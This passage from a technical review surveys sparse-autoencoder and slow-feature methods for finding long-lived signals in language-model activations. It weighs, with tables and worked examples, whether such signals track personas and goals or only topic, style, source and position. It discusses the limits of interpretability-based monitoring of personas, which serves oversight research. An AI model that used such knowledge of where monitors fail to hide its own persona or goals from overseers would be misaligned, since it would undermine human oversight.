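| Change to the training | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
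|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random token fewer than 25 back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Reserve 50% of features as high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Reserve 10% of features as high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Replace the contrast with a plain penalty on change | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The last row uses a plain penalty on the squared change between neighbours, which is close to what slow feature analysis minimises. It did worse on subject and question, and the high-level features even came out rougher than before, so much of the benefit came from contrasting one text with others. In the first row, the loss enforces agreement over longer distances, and the features get better at identifying the particular text but not its subject. That is the wrong change for detecting a persona, which should be recognisable across many different texts.

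How much slower are the high-level features? Bhalla and colleagues measured this in several ways, and the answers differ. The comparison here is a Matryoshka SAE, which has the same 20/80 division and the same two-stage reconstruction but no contrastive loss. Lower numbers mean smoother features, and all of them are for Gemma:

| Measure | Temporal, high-level | Temporal, rest | Matryoshka, first 20% | Matryoshka, rest |
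|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest jump between neighbours | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Repeated pair averages: fast power ÷ slow power | 3.85 | 13.96 | 7.94 | 9.17 |
| Fourier: fast power ÷ slow power | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The contrastive loss has a large effect on jumps between neighbouring tokens, which it trains on, and on the measure in the second row, which repeats the pair-averaging from the first section three times and so covers up to eight tokens. The two SAEs barely differ on the Fourier measure. Across the whole dictionary, the Temporal SAE is about as smooth as the others, so the loss has mostly moved smoothness from one group of features to the other.

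When Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAE on Pythia, the high-level group scored higher than the rest on the first measure (0.18 versus 0.11). Bhalla and colleagues had found the reverse (0.09 versus 0.17). The two papers agree on Gemma. Luo and colleagues also found that R(τ) did not clearly separate the two groups.

Bhalla and colleagues spliced together a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, then plotted the eight most active features along the combined text. Different Temporal SAE features switched on and off near the joins, with little flicker in between. Standard SAEs often had features that fired throughout the combined text. These features were slower than any the Temporal SAE found, but they did not help tell the four texts apart.

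Some of the Temporal SAE's features kept firing after the text had moved to an unrelated subject. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model retains earlier context and that their features pick this up. A broad feature could also fit both texts, since biology and mathematics exam questions share a good deal of formal vocabulary. If the model does retain earlier context, monitoring personas would be harder, because a slow feature for a pirate persona could stay active for some time after the user had told the model to drop it.

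The researchers also applied the slow features to pairs of chatbot answers in which human raters had preferred one for being harmless. Averaged over each answer, features for crime and violent behaviour were stronger in the rejected answers, as expected. So were features for formal language, quotations and transition words, but these tracked answer length, which averaged 49 tokens for rejected answers and 38 for preferred ones. The slow features therefore reflected a flaw in the data as well as harmful content, and the researchers needed a separate check to distinguish the two.

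Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) object to the whole design in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They observe that features for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions in a text and do not vary smoothly from one token to the next, so a loss that pushes features to agree between neighbouring tokens suits them poorly. Their SAE encodes the average activation over a whole turn of conversation, which they describe as a low-pass filter.

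### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues divide each activation by whether earlier tokens predict it. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, works in four steps:

1. Encode the earlier tokens of the text with a dictionary of features.
2. Take a weighted average of these codes, with weights that depend on the current token. This is the predictable code.
3. Subtract whatever the predictable code explains from the current activation.
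4. Encode the remainder with a small number of features. This is the novel code.

Training optimizes the two codes to reconstruct the activation together, and limits the number of active features only in the novel code. In a version that Luo and colleagues trained on Gemma, the two codes together used about 3,700 features per token, 20 of them from the novel code.

The predictable code is a weighted average over hundreds of earlier tokens, so by construction it changes slowly as each new token arrives, unless the weights shift. They can shift suddenly, because the current token sets them. The term "predictable" is slightly too strong, because the method uses the current activation to pick the parts of the past that resemble it and does not forecast from the past alone.

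Lubana and colleagues checked whether the two codes correspond to slow and fast features by taking the Fourier transform of Gemma's activations along each text. They split the spectrum at the frequency that divides its energy equally, then compared each code with the low-frequency and high-frequency halves. They used CKA, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely two representations agree on which pairs of tokens are similar.

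| | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs (three kinds) | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

This is the clearest numerical separation of the three methods, and it supports the complaint that standard SAEs favour fast detail. But splitting by energy doesn't set the boundary at a fixed number of tokens. A large constant offset in the activations, like the 100 added to the example in the previous section, would move the boundary towards the slow end. "Slow" might then mean hundreds of tokens in one text and a handful in another.

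There are signs of such an offset. The predictable code makes up about 75 to 80% of the reconstruction by norm (the length of the vector), but it explains only 11 to 17% of the variance, against 64 to 66% for the novel code. In the worked example with 100 added (103, 101, 103, 101, 107, 105, 107, 105), a constant guess of 104 reproduces nearly all of the signal's length and none of its variance. Much of the predictable code's norm may likewise come from a constant offset. A persona has to change the activations somehow, so whatever the predictable code holds about it would have to be within that 11 to 17% of the variance.

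The story tests measure this varying part, because Lubana and colleagues subtract each code's mean first. They had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events, then compared the codes of every pair of tokens. In the predictable code, tokens from the same event resembled each other much more than tokens from different events. The novel code and the standard SAEs showed little similarity in either case. They tended to group tokens by word, so one "and" resembled another elsewhere in the story.

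Two tokens from the same event are usually close together, and averaging over earlier tokens makes close tokens similar whatever the story is about. Comparing pairs within an event to equally distant pairs that cross an event boundary would remove the influence of distance. The attention weights provide some evidence of an effect beyond distance, since they form blocks that seem to line up with parts of events.

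Another test used sentences that mislead the reader, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 of these with 50 plain versions ("The sailors man the boat"). The similarity between subject, verb and object was nearly the same for both kinds of sentence in the predictable code, but differed a lot in the standard SAEs. They interpret this as a sign that the predictable code represents the sentence's correct grammatical structure. The same result would also appear if averaging had blurred the difference between "the old" and "the sailors".

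In one test, the model read a random walk of 500 steps along an invented graph whose nodes were ordinary words, such as "apple" and "car". The model could not have learned the graph in training, so it had to infer it from the text. In two-dimensional plots of the codes, only the predictable code clearly showed the graph's shape. The connections between words stay fixed throughout the walk, but the position on the graph changes at every token. So information that comes from context does not have to change slowly. A goal could likewise stay fixed while the activations it produces change with every step towards it.

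Lubana and colleagues also tried the method on dialogue, where the predictable code separated user tokens from assistant tokens. They edited this code to change the model's predictions on the graph.

The method worked best halfway through the model. In a layer about 81% of the way through a Llama model, the novel code accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues think this reflects the model itself, since a late layer has to produce the next word and can drop context it no longer needs. Kai and colleagues saw the opposite trend in Llama-2-7B, where energy moved towards the slow components in later layers. They measured keys and values rather than the residual stream, so both findings could be right, but researchers can't tell from either which layer to search for a persona.

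Training could also fail in middle layers. With Llama, the novel code often dominated late in training and made the predictable code useless, until the researchers changed how the novel code's features are selected. The same objective on the same data therefore does not always separate slow features from fast ones.

### Persistent SAEs

Temporal SAEs fix in advance which features are slow, and Temporal Feature Analysis fixes in advance which of its codes is slow. The Persistent SAE that Luo and colleagues introduced, described in the first section, learns how slow each feature is during training. Each feature has a running average with its own learned λ, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from these averages. The objective doesn't reward slowness directly, so a feature's λ rises only if retaining more of its past values helps reconstruct later activations.

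It rarely helps for long. Luo and colleagues report the learned values of λ, and the half-life formula from the first section turns them into tokens:

| | λ | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One λ shared by all features, Pythia-160M | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Median feature, Pythia-160M | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| 95th percentile, Pythia-160M | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 95th percentile, Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| Slowest example printed, Pythia-160M | 0.70 | 2.0 |
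| Slowest example printed, Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 | 8.1 |

In the small model, 95% of features lose at least half of a value within one token. Even the slowest printed example, a cosmology feature in Gemma, keeps only about 1% after 50 tokens. The 256-token training sequences do not explain this fast decay. When Luo and colleagues varied the length from 32 to 512 tokens, the 95th percentile of λ, the fraction of a value kept from one token to the next, rose only from 0.39 to 0.50. Features in larger models decayed more slowly, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between model size and median λ across ten models, but they still kept values for far fewer tokens than a persona lasts.

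So when a slow feature follows a subject for a hundred tokens, it must fire repeatedly along the way. Its raw activations, before averaging, support this. On Gemma, the slowest 1% of features score 0.26 on the jump measure, rougher than the fastest half (0.20). They fire more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, while fast features fire more at nouns. This fits Der and colleagues' remark about scattered firing. A running average can join up the scattered points, but a penalty on neighbouring tokens cannot.

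Most of the printed examples of slow features represent topics: cosmology, cancer registries, muscle cars, Banach spaces, and microbes in alpine meadows. One, for "expressions of self-acceptance and emotional support in personal growth narratives", partly concerns the writer's voice. The examples of fast features represent strings such as "U.S. Pat. No." or the opening of a JavaScript function.

Luo and colleagues tested how well the slow features track a subject by joining one sentence each from biology, physics, business ethics and politics. They tested only one such sequence. They subtracted the mean over the sequence and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens. For the slowest 1% of features, the average similarity was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. The gap was 0.14 for the Temporal SAE's high-level group. It was only 0.03 for the raw activations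 of the slowest 1%, so nearly all of the 0.57 came from averaging.

A larger test with longer segments compared two continuations, a new document on the same subject and one on a different subject. For each feature that had fired in the first segment, Luo and colleagues tracked the features that usually fire near it. These features were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. Random features with similar λ and firing rates showed no difference. A smooth signal alone would not explain the effect of subject, because both continuations begin with a break.

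### Is the slowness built in?

A critic can object that these results are circular because each method makes its features smooth. A Temporal SAE penalises change between neighbouring tokens, Temporal Feature Analysis averages over earlier tokens, and a Persistent SAE contains a low-pass filter. As with the low-pass filters in the first section, smoothness that a method imposes is not evidence about the language model. Luo and colleagues concede that their slow features are smooth "partly by construction".

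The objection applies to the test with four subjects as well as to the smoothness scores. Pure noise, smoothed with a running average and cut into four segments of 25 tokens, has an expected gap between within-segment and across-segment centred similarity of about 0.3 with λ = 0.8 and about 0.5 with λ = 0.9. This gap appears without any subjects because neighbouring tokens share most of their average. Luo and colleagues found a gap of 0.57, which is higher, but not by enough to prove much. The Temporal SAE's 0.14 looks worse partly because that method does not average.

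Labels are a better way to distinguish informative slow features from smooth noise, because noise wouldn't help a probe predict whether an unseen document is about astronomy or business ethics. The Temporal SAE's gains on subject and question therefore show that its slow features hold information about the text. Luo and colleagues' probes show the same on texts that switch between subjects, where the slowest features predicted the current subject nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels. The measurements on standard SAEs, which aren't trained to produce slow features, suggest the same.

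The remaining explanation, from the previous section, is that averaging makes any document-level property easier to read. Luo and colleagues tested this by adding a running average after the encoder of a standard Gemma SAE, without changing the encoder itself. The probe scores below are AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a token from the right subject above one from another subject, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes could use either 1% of the features or all of them.

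| | Variance explained | Probe on 1% of features | Probe on all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| with average added, λ = 0.5 | 66% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| with average added, λ = 0.9 | 33% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| with average added, λ = 0.99 | 12% | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| with a learned λ per feature added | 73% | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE, random features | 73% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
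| Persistent SAE, slowest features | 73% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the Persistent SAE outperforms every average added afterwards. The table supports this for small sets of features. The slowest 1% (164 features) reach 0.80, and no other row exceeds 0.65. Training the features and their memories together concentrated information about the subject in a few features, which could be found using λ without any labels.

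With all features available, the plain average at λ = 0.9 scores 0.91 and the Persistent SAE scores 0.83. The Persistent SAE therefore extracts no more about the subject than simple averaging does, but it concentrates that information in fewer features. The comparison at 1% also slightly favors the Persistent SAE, because most of the averaged versions used randomly chosen features. Using subject labels to choose their best 1% would be fairer.

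The first column of the table may be the best evidence for the timescale view. Forcing one long memory on every feature reduces the variance explained from 73% to 33% and then 12%, so a large part of the activation does change from token to token. The subject can be read from a small set of slowly averaged features, and training can separate these from the fast-changing part.

These experiments used labels for subject, topic, event and the identity of the text, but none labelled tokens by persona or goal. A persona that lasts through a conversation stays constant, as a subject does, so it is reasonable to expect some slow features to respond to it. The experiments don't show whether those features would respond to the persona itself or to the subjects and vocabulary that come with it.

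### Features of whole passages

More recently, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Token Scale* that any SAE that has to reconstruct individual tokens, including a Temporal SAE, will devote features to wording and formatting. When a judge model rated random samples of 1,000 features, the contrastive loss did not increase the share that stood for a stable concept rather than a surface pattern, which was 17.2% for a standard SAE and 16.8% for a Temporal SAE.

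Wang and colleagues' chunk-level SAEs work on passages of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, averages the activations over a passage and reconstructs that average. Another, Cross-Chunk, uses the average of one passage to predict the average of the passage next to it. The language model processes the two passages separately, so attention can't carry information between them. Wang and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same billion tokens, using activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model without chatbot training.

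Mean-Chunk doubled the share of features that represented concepts, to 34.8%. Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. Given one passage and 749 candidates, it ranked the correct match in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE.

Cross-Chunk also avoids most of the circularity objection. Only the content of the two passages makes neighbouring codes similar, so a feature that fires in both reflects something they share. This can be the subject, the author's style or the formatting of the source.

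Averaging alone did not help when Wang and colleagues took scientific papers from eight fields and checked how often a paper's nearest neighbours came from the same field. Mean-Chunk scored 66.6% and the standard SAE 66.7%, while the Temporal SAE reached 67.8% and Cross-Chunk 70.6%. In this test, the standard SAE's codes were also averaged over the document. As with the customer queries in the previous section, a slow filter adds little once the classifier already pools the whole text, so Cross-Chunk's advantage must come from what it predicts.

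The result that goes furthest beyond topic is on backtracking, where a writer gives up one plan and tries another. Words like "wait" often mark it, but a sentence can backtrack without them, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". Wang and colleagues picked one feature per SAE for backtracking, then removed the marker words from the test passages while keeping the change of plan. Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of these passages, while the standard and Temporal SAEs detected under 5%. The Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate on the original passages across the types of reasoning they tested, so it seems to have relied heavily on the wording.

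The drawback is poor time resolution, because a feature of a 512-token passage cannot show at which token a plan or persona changed. Backtracking is closer to a goal than a school subject is, but the model in this test only reads about someone changing plans and has no plan of its own to change.

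## The rival reading that slow components record topic, style and source

Text scraped from the web has many properties that last for hundreds of tokens. A privacy policy stays in legal language throughout, and every page of an online shop follows the same template. The rival reading is that the slow part of a model's activations mostly records properties like these. The automated explanations that Luo and colleagues collected fit this reading, since most of their slow features stand for broad topics.

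The most direct evidence comes from a preliminary experiment posted on an online forum in 2026. Its author searched the residual stream for slow directions, without training a sparse autoencoder, and then looked at the passages where those directions were strongest.

### Searching the residual stream for slow directions

The activations came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, roughly halfway through the model. The inputs were 5,000 documents of 1,024 tokens each from C4, a large collection of scraped web pages. The author used 4,000 documents to find directions and the other 1,000 to measure those directions.

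The author computed the timescale of each direction in four steps:

1. Project every token's activation onto the direction, which gives one signal per document.
2. Subtract each document's own mean from its signal.
3. Compute the autocorrelation within each document and average the curves over all documents.
4. Smooth the averaged curve slightly and find the lag at which it first falls below a fixed threshold.

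To find slow directions, the author looked for those that maximise

vᵀ C v ÷ vᵀ C₀ v

where v is the direction, C₀ holds the covariances between activation entries at the same token, and C combines their covariances between tokens at several different distances. The numerator is large when the signal at one token predicts the signal further along. The denominator stops the search from simply picking directions with a large variance. This is a close relative of slow feature analysis, which compares each token only with the next.

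The search returned 256 slow directions. For comparison, the author measured 512 random directions and the first 256 principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. The 90th-percentile timescale was 17 tokens for the slow directions and 1 token for each comparison set. Nine in ten of the slow directions therefore had a timescale no longer than a sentence.

Most of the slowness sits in a few directions. The author took each direction's timescale above the random median as its excess, and about 31 directions accounted for 80% of the total. That is 1.3% of the 2,304 dimensions in the activation space. Random mixtures of these directions are slow too, with a median timescale of 25 tokens, but the slowest few stand far above the rest:

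| Slowest directions in the mixture | Median timescale in tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 492 |
| 2 | 298 |
| 3 | 201 |
| 5 | 116 |
| 8 | 87 |
| 13 | 30 |
| 31 | 25 |

If a persona lasts for hundreds of tokens and shows up in this analysis at all, it should be among the top five or so components.

The author then removed sets of directions from the activations and measured the remaining slowness with a new set of directions fitted on other documents. Removing enough of the slow directions almost eliminated the slowness. Removing the same number of top principal components worked just as well, while removing 256 random directions made little difference. The result for the principal components is puzzling because they are fast, and the top 31 contain only 9% of the 31 slow directions.

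A small example shows how fast signals can combine into a slow one:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A + B | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A and B are uncorrelated with each other, and their autocorrelations at lag 1 are −0.25 and 0, so both have a timescale of 1 token by the forum author's definition. Their sum is a step with an autocorrelation of 0.63, and the step cannot be recovered without both A and B. In the same way, the principal components combine to form slow directions without being slow themselves. Looking through the largest principal components one at a time could therefore miss a persona.

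The timescale measure can miss a weak but persistent persona signal. Suppose a persona that comes and goes within a document accounts for 20% of the variance along some direction, and individual words account for the rest. The autocorrelation drops to about 0.2 at the first lag and stays near that level for many tokens, so any threshold above 0.2 gives a timescale of 1 token. A timescale of 1 therefore doesn't establish the forum author's claim that random directions carry essentially no signal from one position to another. They may carry a faint signal that averaging would bring out, as it did for topic in BERT.

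The slow directions also overlapped with attention's outputs more than random directions did, even after correcting for the overlap that any high-variance directions would show. This overlap would be expected if attention sustains the slow signals, since only attention moves information between tokens, but the author notes that it does not prove that attention does so.

### What the slow directions respond to

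For each direction, the author set a threshold that only 5% of tokens exceed, then counted how many of 500 documents contained at least eight consecutive tokens above it. The median count was 126 for random mixtures of the slow directions, 18 for mixtures of the top 31 principal components, and in the low single digits for other comparison directions.

This count adds less than it seems to. A signal that changes quickly from token to token almost never stays above a high value for eight tokens in a row, so slow directions will score higher whatever they represent. The passages are more informative. They shared a register, a subject area, a page format, a source template or leftover text from scraping, and one of the labels is "Legal/privacy boilerplate". The author concludes that the slow directions mostly track lasting properties of web documents, and that they are not yet evidence of clean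 concepts or of variables used in reasoning. The labels are rough summaries of extreme examples, and the author inspected only ten sampled directions of each kind.

The measurement probably biased the result this way. Its second step subtracts each document's mean, so a direction counts as slow only if it changes within the document, over tens or hundreds of tokens. The sections of a web page change on this scale, from menu to article to comments to legal footer. The page's author and language usually stay the same throughout, so a direction that tracked only them would not count as slow.

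The forum author distinguishes held states from live variables. A held state stays at one level throughout a passage and takes a different level in another passage. A live variable, such as a running count or an intermediate result in a proof, changes as the text proceeds but stays encoded in the same direction. The directions found in C4 look like held states. To find live variables, the author proposes using texts with a labelled running quantity and checking whether each slow direction follows that quantity or only something constant in the document. An assumed persona would be a held state and progress towards a goal would be a live variable, but a search on web pages is unlikely to reveal either.

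### Hidden variables in a synthetic grammar

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, offer a more ambitious account of the same slowness. They argue that long autocorrelation appears when a model keeps encoding latent variables, hidden properties that shape a long stretch of text. On their account, deeper layers encode more abstract latents, which govern longer stretches, and so deeper layers have longer memories. They measure this with

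c(τ) = average of φ(T−τ) · φ(T)

where φ(t) is the whole activation vector at token t, T is the last token, and τ is the lag. Before multiplying, they subtract the average activation at each position over many texts and rescale so that the average squared length is 1. Unlike the autocorrelation of a single direction, c(τ) covers all directions at once and gives more weight to those with more variance. It also keeps each text's own mean, which the forum experiment subtracts.

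If the activation at each position only marked the word there, c(τ) would measure how much more often than chance the same word occurs at the two positions being compared. With real activations, it does the same for whatever the model encodes. If the model encodes "this is legal text" along the same direction at both positions, that adds to c(τ). If the direction changes between them, the encoding adds much less or nothing. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that a model need not keep the direction fixed, so neither their measure nor the forum author's would detect a persona whose direction moved during a conversation.

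Nobody knows what the latent variables are in ordinary text, so the researchers began with an artificial language. Each sentence starts as one of 32 symbols at the top of a tree. A fixed rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, other rules replace each of those with a pair, and after five rounds there are 32 tokens. Every symbol has eight possible pairs, and no pair can come from two different symbols, so one can work back from any sentence to its tree. The 31 hidden symbols above the tokens are the latent variables. The lowest govern 2 tokens each, and those higher up govern 4, 8, 16 or all 32.

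Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-layer model on this language until its predictions were nearly optimal. They then used regression to write each activation as a sum of separate codes, one for each hidden symbol and each token. They could predict c(τ) from these codes alone.

The calculation predicts that correlation drops in steps as the lag increases. At token 31, the model should hold summaries of tokens 29–30, 25–28 and 17–24, which should produce correlation up to lags 1, 3 and 7 respectively. In layer 4, c(τ) did fall by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8. The codes accounted for about 55 to 95% of the measured curve. Most of the remainder was at the shortest lags and came from combinations of variables that a sum of separate codes can't represent.

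The summary of tokens 17–24 accounted for 74 to 83% of the correlation at lags 4 to 7, but only 1.3% of the variance of the layer-4 activation at token 31. A small component can therefore dominate the long-range correlation if the rest of the activation has changed by the later token. This is encouraging for detecting personas if a persona takes up little of the activation at each token.

During training, the staircase also gained a new step each time the model had learned another level of the tree. This is stronger evidence that the correlation is related to the latents than a match at the end of training alone would be. These results come from one grammar and one training run.

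Correlations grew longer with depth only up to layer 3, even in a language built to suit the theory. Layer 4's correlation curve was two to four times lower than layer 3's at lags 1 to 7, and the persistent codes had mostly disappeared in layer 5, which prepares the prediction of the next token.

The model's activations were persistent even before it had learned anything about its language, which helps the rival reading. Every layer of the untrained model had a positive autocorrelation that hardly depended on the lag, rising from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4. An untrained model attends almost equally to all earlier tokens, so each activation contains something like an average of the text so far, and two tokens share most of that average. Training removed most of this flat part and replaced it with the staircase.

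### Persistence in five pretrained models

Cagnetta and Acevedo then tested five pretrained models on ordinary English text from Wikipedia and the Pile: Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Since the latent variables of real text are unknown, they used the features of existing sparse autoencoders instead. A feature's persistence is the number of consecutive tokens on which it fires.

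In every model, the autocorrelation summed over all lags grew with depth. The persistence of the features also grew, but levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Across layers, the two quantities correlated at between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model, the text and the averaging method. These correlations are weak evidence that persistent features cause the autocorrelation, because they have only one point per layer and any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate across layers.

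Features also persist only briefly. In Gemma 2 2B, the average run of a feature grew from 1.1 tokens at the bottom of the model to 1.8 tokens higher up. Allowing a feature to drop out for one token without ending its run lengthens the average by 10 to 44%. Some features run for tens of tokens, but fewer than 1% in any layer average more than 25. Luo and colleagues found similarly short half-lives.

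The removal experiment is better evidence. Cagnetta and Acevedo took long runs of persistent features, removed the feature's direction from every activation in the run except the last, and measured how much the correlation with that last activation fell. As a control, they removed a feature that was active at the start of the run but did not persist. The ranges cover the two text collections:

| Fall in autocorrelation | One persistent feature | Three persistent features | All active features | Non-persistent control |
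|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12–13% | 18–24% | 44–60% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3–4% | 6–8% | 59–68% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 5–6% | 53% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 4–6% | 64–68% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 10–20% | 66–68% | 0.1–0.2% |

Some of the gap between persistent features and controls comes from their difference in size. In Gemma 2 9B on Wikipedia text, the persistent feature made up a median of 1.2% of the activation's squared length, four times as much as the control. But a fourfold difference in size can't explain a 3.0% fall for the persistent feature and a fall that rounds to zero for the control.

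When the comparison was moved to a token just after the run, removing the feature made a difference of at most 0.5% in Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia, removing it still caused a fall of 7 to 9% up to three tokens after the feature had switched off. The activations evidently still pointed partly along the feature's direction after the feature was no longer active in the autoencoder, so run lengths understate how long a signal lasts.

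The removal experiment shows which features produce the autocorrelation. It edits recorded activations and recomputes their correlation, so it doesn't test whether the persistent features affect which words the model produces. It also doesn't show what those features represent, and a feature for a shop's page template could produce every number in the table. Cagnetta and Acevedo consider it an advantage that their measure needs no knowledge of content. This helps in studying the shape of the correlation, but telling whether the features record persona and goals or topic, style and source requires knowing their content.

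### What shuffling and subtracting the mean remove

Older work supplies a convenient way to compare the controls. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the activation at token t of text c into four parts:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

The global mean μ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part pos(t) is the average over texts at position t, minus μ. The context part ctx(c) is the average over the tokens of text c, minus μ. Whatever is left goes into the remainder, resid. Each common control acts on different parts:

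| Control | Global mean | Position | Context | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract one mean for all texts | removes | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Subtract the mean at each position | removes | removes | keeps | keeps |
| Subtract each text's own mean | removes | keeps | removes | keeps |
| Shuffle the activations within each text | keeps | scrambles | keeps | scrambles |

A persona that lasts for a whole text goes into the context part, along with the text's topic, author and formatting. A persona that begins halfway through is split between the context part and the remainder.

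Shuffling and subtracting the text's mean are thus complementary, and Cagnetta and Acevedo give the exact relation. Let m be the mean activation of a text with T tokens, and let V be the average squared distance of its activations from m. After random shuffling, the expected product of the activations at any two different positions is

‖m‖² − V/(T − 1)

whatever the lag. The eight-token signal from the first section can serve as an illustration, if the average over all texts is 0. Its own mean is 4 and its variance is 5, so the expected product after shuffling is 16 − 5/7, or about 15.3. In a text of a thousand tokens, the last term is negligible. Shuffling then leaves a flat line at ‖m‖², and subtracting the mean as well leaves practically nothing.

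In the forum experiment, shuffling token positions cut the 90th-percentile timescale from 17 tokens to 1. The author takes this as proof that the mix of words in a document can't explain the slowness alone. But the timescale calculation had already subtracted each document's mean. If the author shuffled the activations, the formula guarantees an autocorrelation of about −0.001 for any direction, so the timescale was certain to fall. If the author shuffled the words and ran the model again, the result is more informative, but it still doesn't rule out vocabulary as the explanation, because shuffling also scatters words that were close together, such as the legal terms of a privacy notice in the third paragraph. The shuffled control of Luo and colleagues disturbed the text less because it kept whole sentences intact, and the forum author plans a similar control.

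Cagnetta and Acevedo ran both controls on pretrained models. In the original order, c(τ) falls over short lags and then settles on a plateau, which is higher in deeper layers. Shuffling the tokens removed only the fall, and subtracting each text's mean removed only the plateau. The very long memory of the deepest layers is therefore a constant offset that all tokens of a text share, whatever their order.

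The autocorrelation that remains after subtracting the mean depends on token order. It grew through the first half of the network and then levelled off or declined. In most cases it followed the persistence of the features more closely than the full autocorrelation did. For Gemma 2 2B, its correlation with feature persistence across layers was 0.94, compared with 0.86 for the full autocorrelation. After shuffling, the average length of feature runs no longer grew much with depth and stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 tokens, so features fire in longer runs than their frequency alone would produce.

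The split may help explain why Kai et al. and Lubana et al. disagree on whether slow components gain or lose weight in later layers. If the constant offset keeps growing with depth while the changing part levels off, the answer depends on how heavily a method counts the offset.

Cagnetta and Acevedo warn against treating the offset as an artefact, since a text's mean may encode something that matters throughout the text. Song and Zhong's results support them. In GPT-2, the context parts of excerpts in the same cluster had an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for excerpts in different clusters. These clusters correspond to documents and topics, but excerpts from the same document also share an author, style and source, so we can't tell from the clusters which of these the offset encodes. With Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, the contrast was weak, at 0.60 compared with 0.47.

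The untrained model's flat autocorrelation resembles the plateau in pretrained models and also rises with depth, although it carries no learned information. Measuring autocorrelation in an untrained copy of Gemma on the same text would therefore show how much of the trained model's plateau comes from attention's averaging alone.

### Slow trends from position alone

A signal can also drift slowly because the model represents how far it is into the text. Song and Zhong found that the position component of a model's activations follows a smooth curve, often a spiral, as token position increases, and that it occupies only about ten dimensions. When they applied the discrete cosine transform to a table of similarities between GPT-2's position vectors, the three lowest frequencies held 95.4% of the energy and the ten lowest held 99.7%.

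The smooth curve appears even when the text is meaningless. When Song and Zhong fed sequences of random tokens to BLOOM, another language model, the ten lowest frequencies still held 95.6% of the energy. A low-pass filter would extract a clean slow component from such an input, even though it has no topic, style, source or persona.

How large the position part is depends on the model. Song and Zhong compared its size with that of the activations after subtracting the global mean, and averaged over layers:

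| Model | Relative size of the position part |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.76–0.84 |
| BERT | 0.76–0.78 |
| BLOOM | 0.30–0.31 |
| Llama 2 | 0.07–0.21 |

GPT-2 and BERT add a learned vector for each position to the input. Llama 2 rotates queries and keys, as described for the work of Kai and colleagues, so that attention depends on the distance between two tokens. In principle, this gives the model no direct access to absolute position. The small values for Llama 2 might suggest that newer models no longer have this problem.

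More recent work indicates that it hasn't. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, traced two ways absolute position gets back in. First, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens spread their attention over more tokens. Second, the first token can attend only to itself, which gives it a fixed activation that later tokens pick up through attention. In most models that token is a marker the software adds automatically. Replacing the marker's input vector removed 40% of the second effect for tokens early in the text.

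*Short Data, Long Context* (2026) reports that when the same text was repeated 64 times, the input vectors were identical in every repetition, but the activations moved apart with position, and the gap widened from layer to layer.

Cagnetta and Acevedo subtract the average at each position, so a drift common to all texts can't contribute to their curves. The forum experiment subtracts each document's mean, which leaves such a drift in place, and its author describes no step that would remove it. The slowest direction has a timescale of 492 tokens in documents of 1,024, about what one might see if the value along it changed steadily from the beginning of a document to the end. The shuffle and removal experiments don't rule this out, because shuffling would also destroy a drift, and a sizable position-dependent component would lie mostly within the top principal components.

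Position can't account for all 31 directions, but it could account for the slowest one or two. If the directions only drifted with position, nearly every document would rise above the threshold at the same place, whereas mixtures of the slow directions had long runs in only about a quarter of the documents. Subtracting the mean at each position and repeating the search would be an easy way to settle the question. Without that correction, a direction that rises with position could look like a persona that slowly strengthens over a long conversation.

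### How far the two readings conflict

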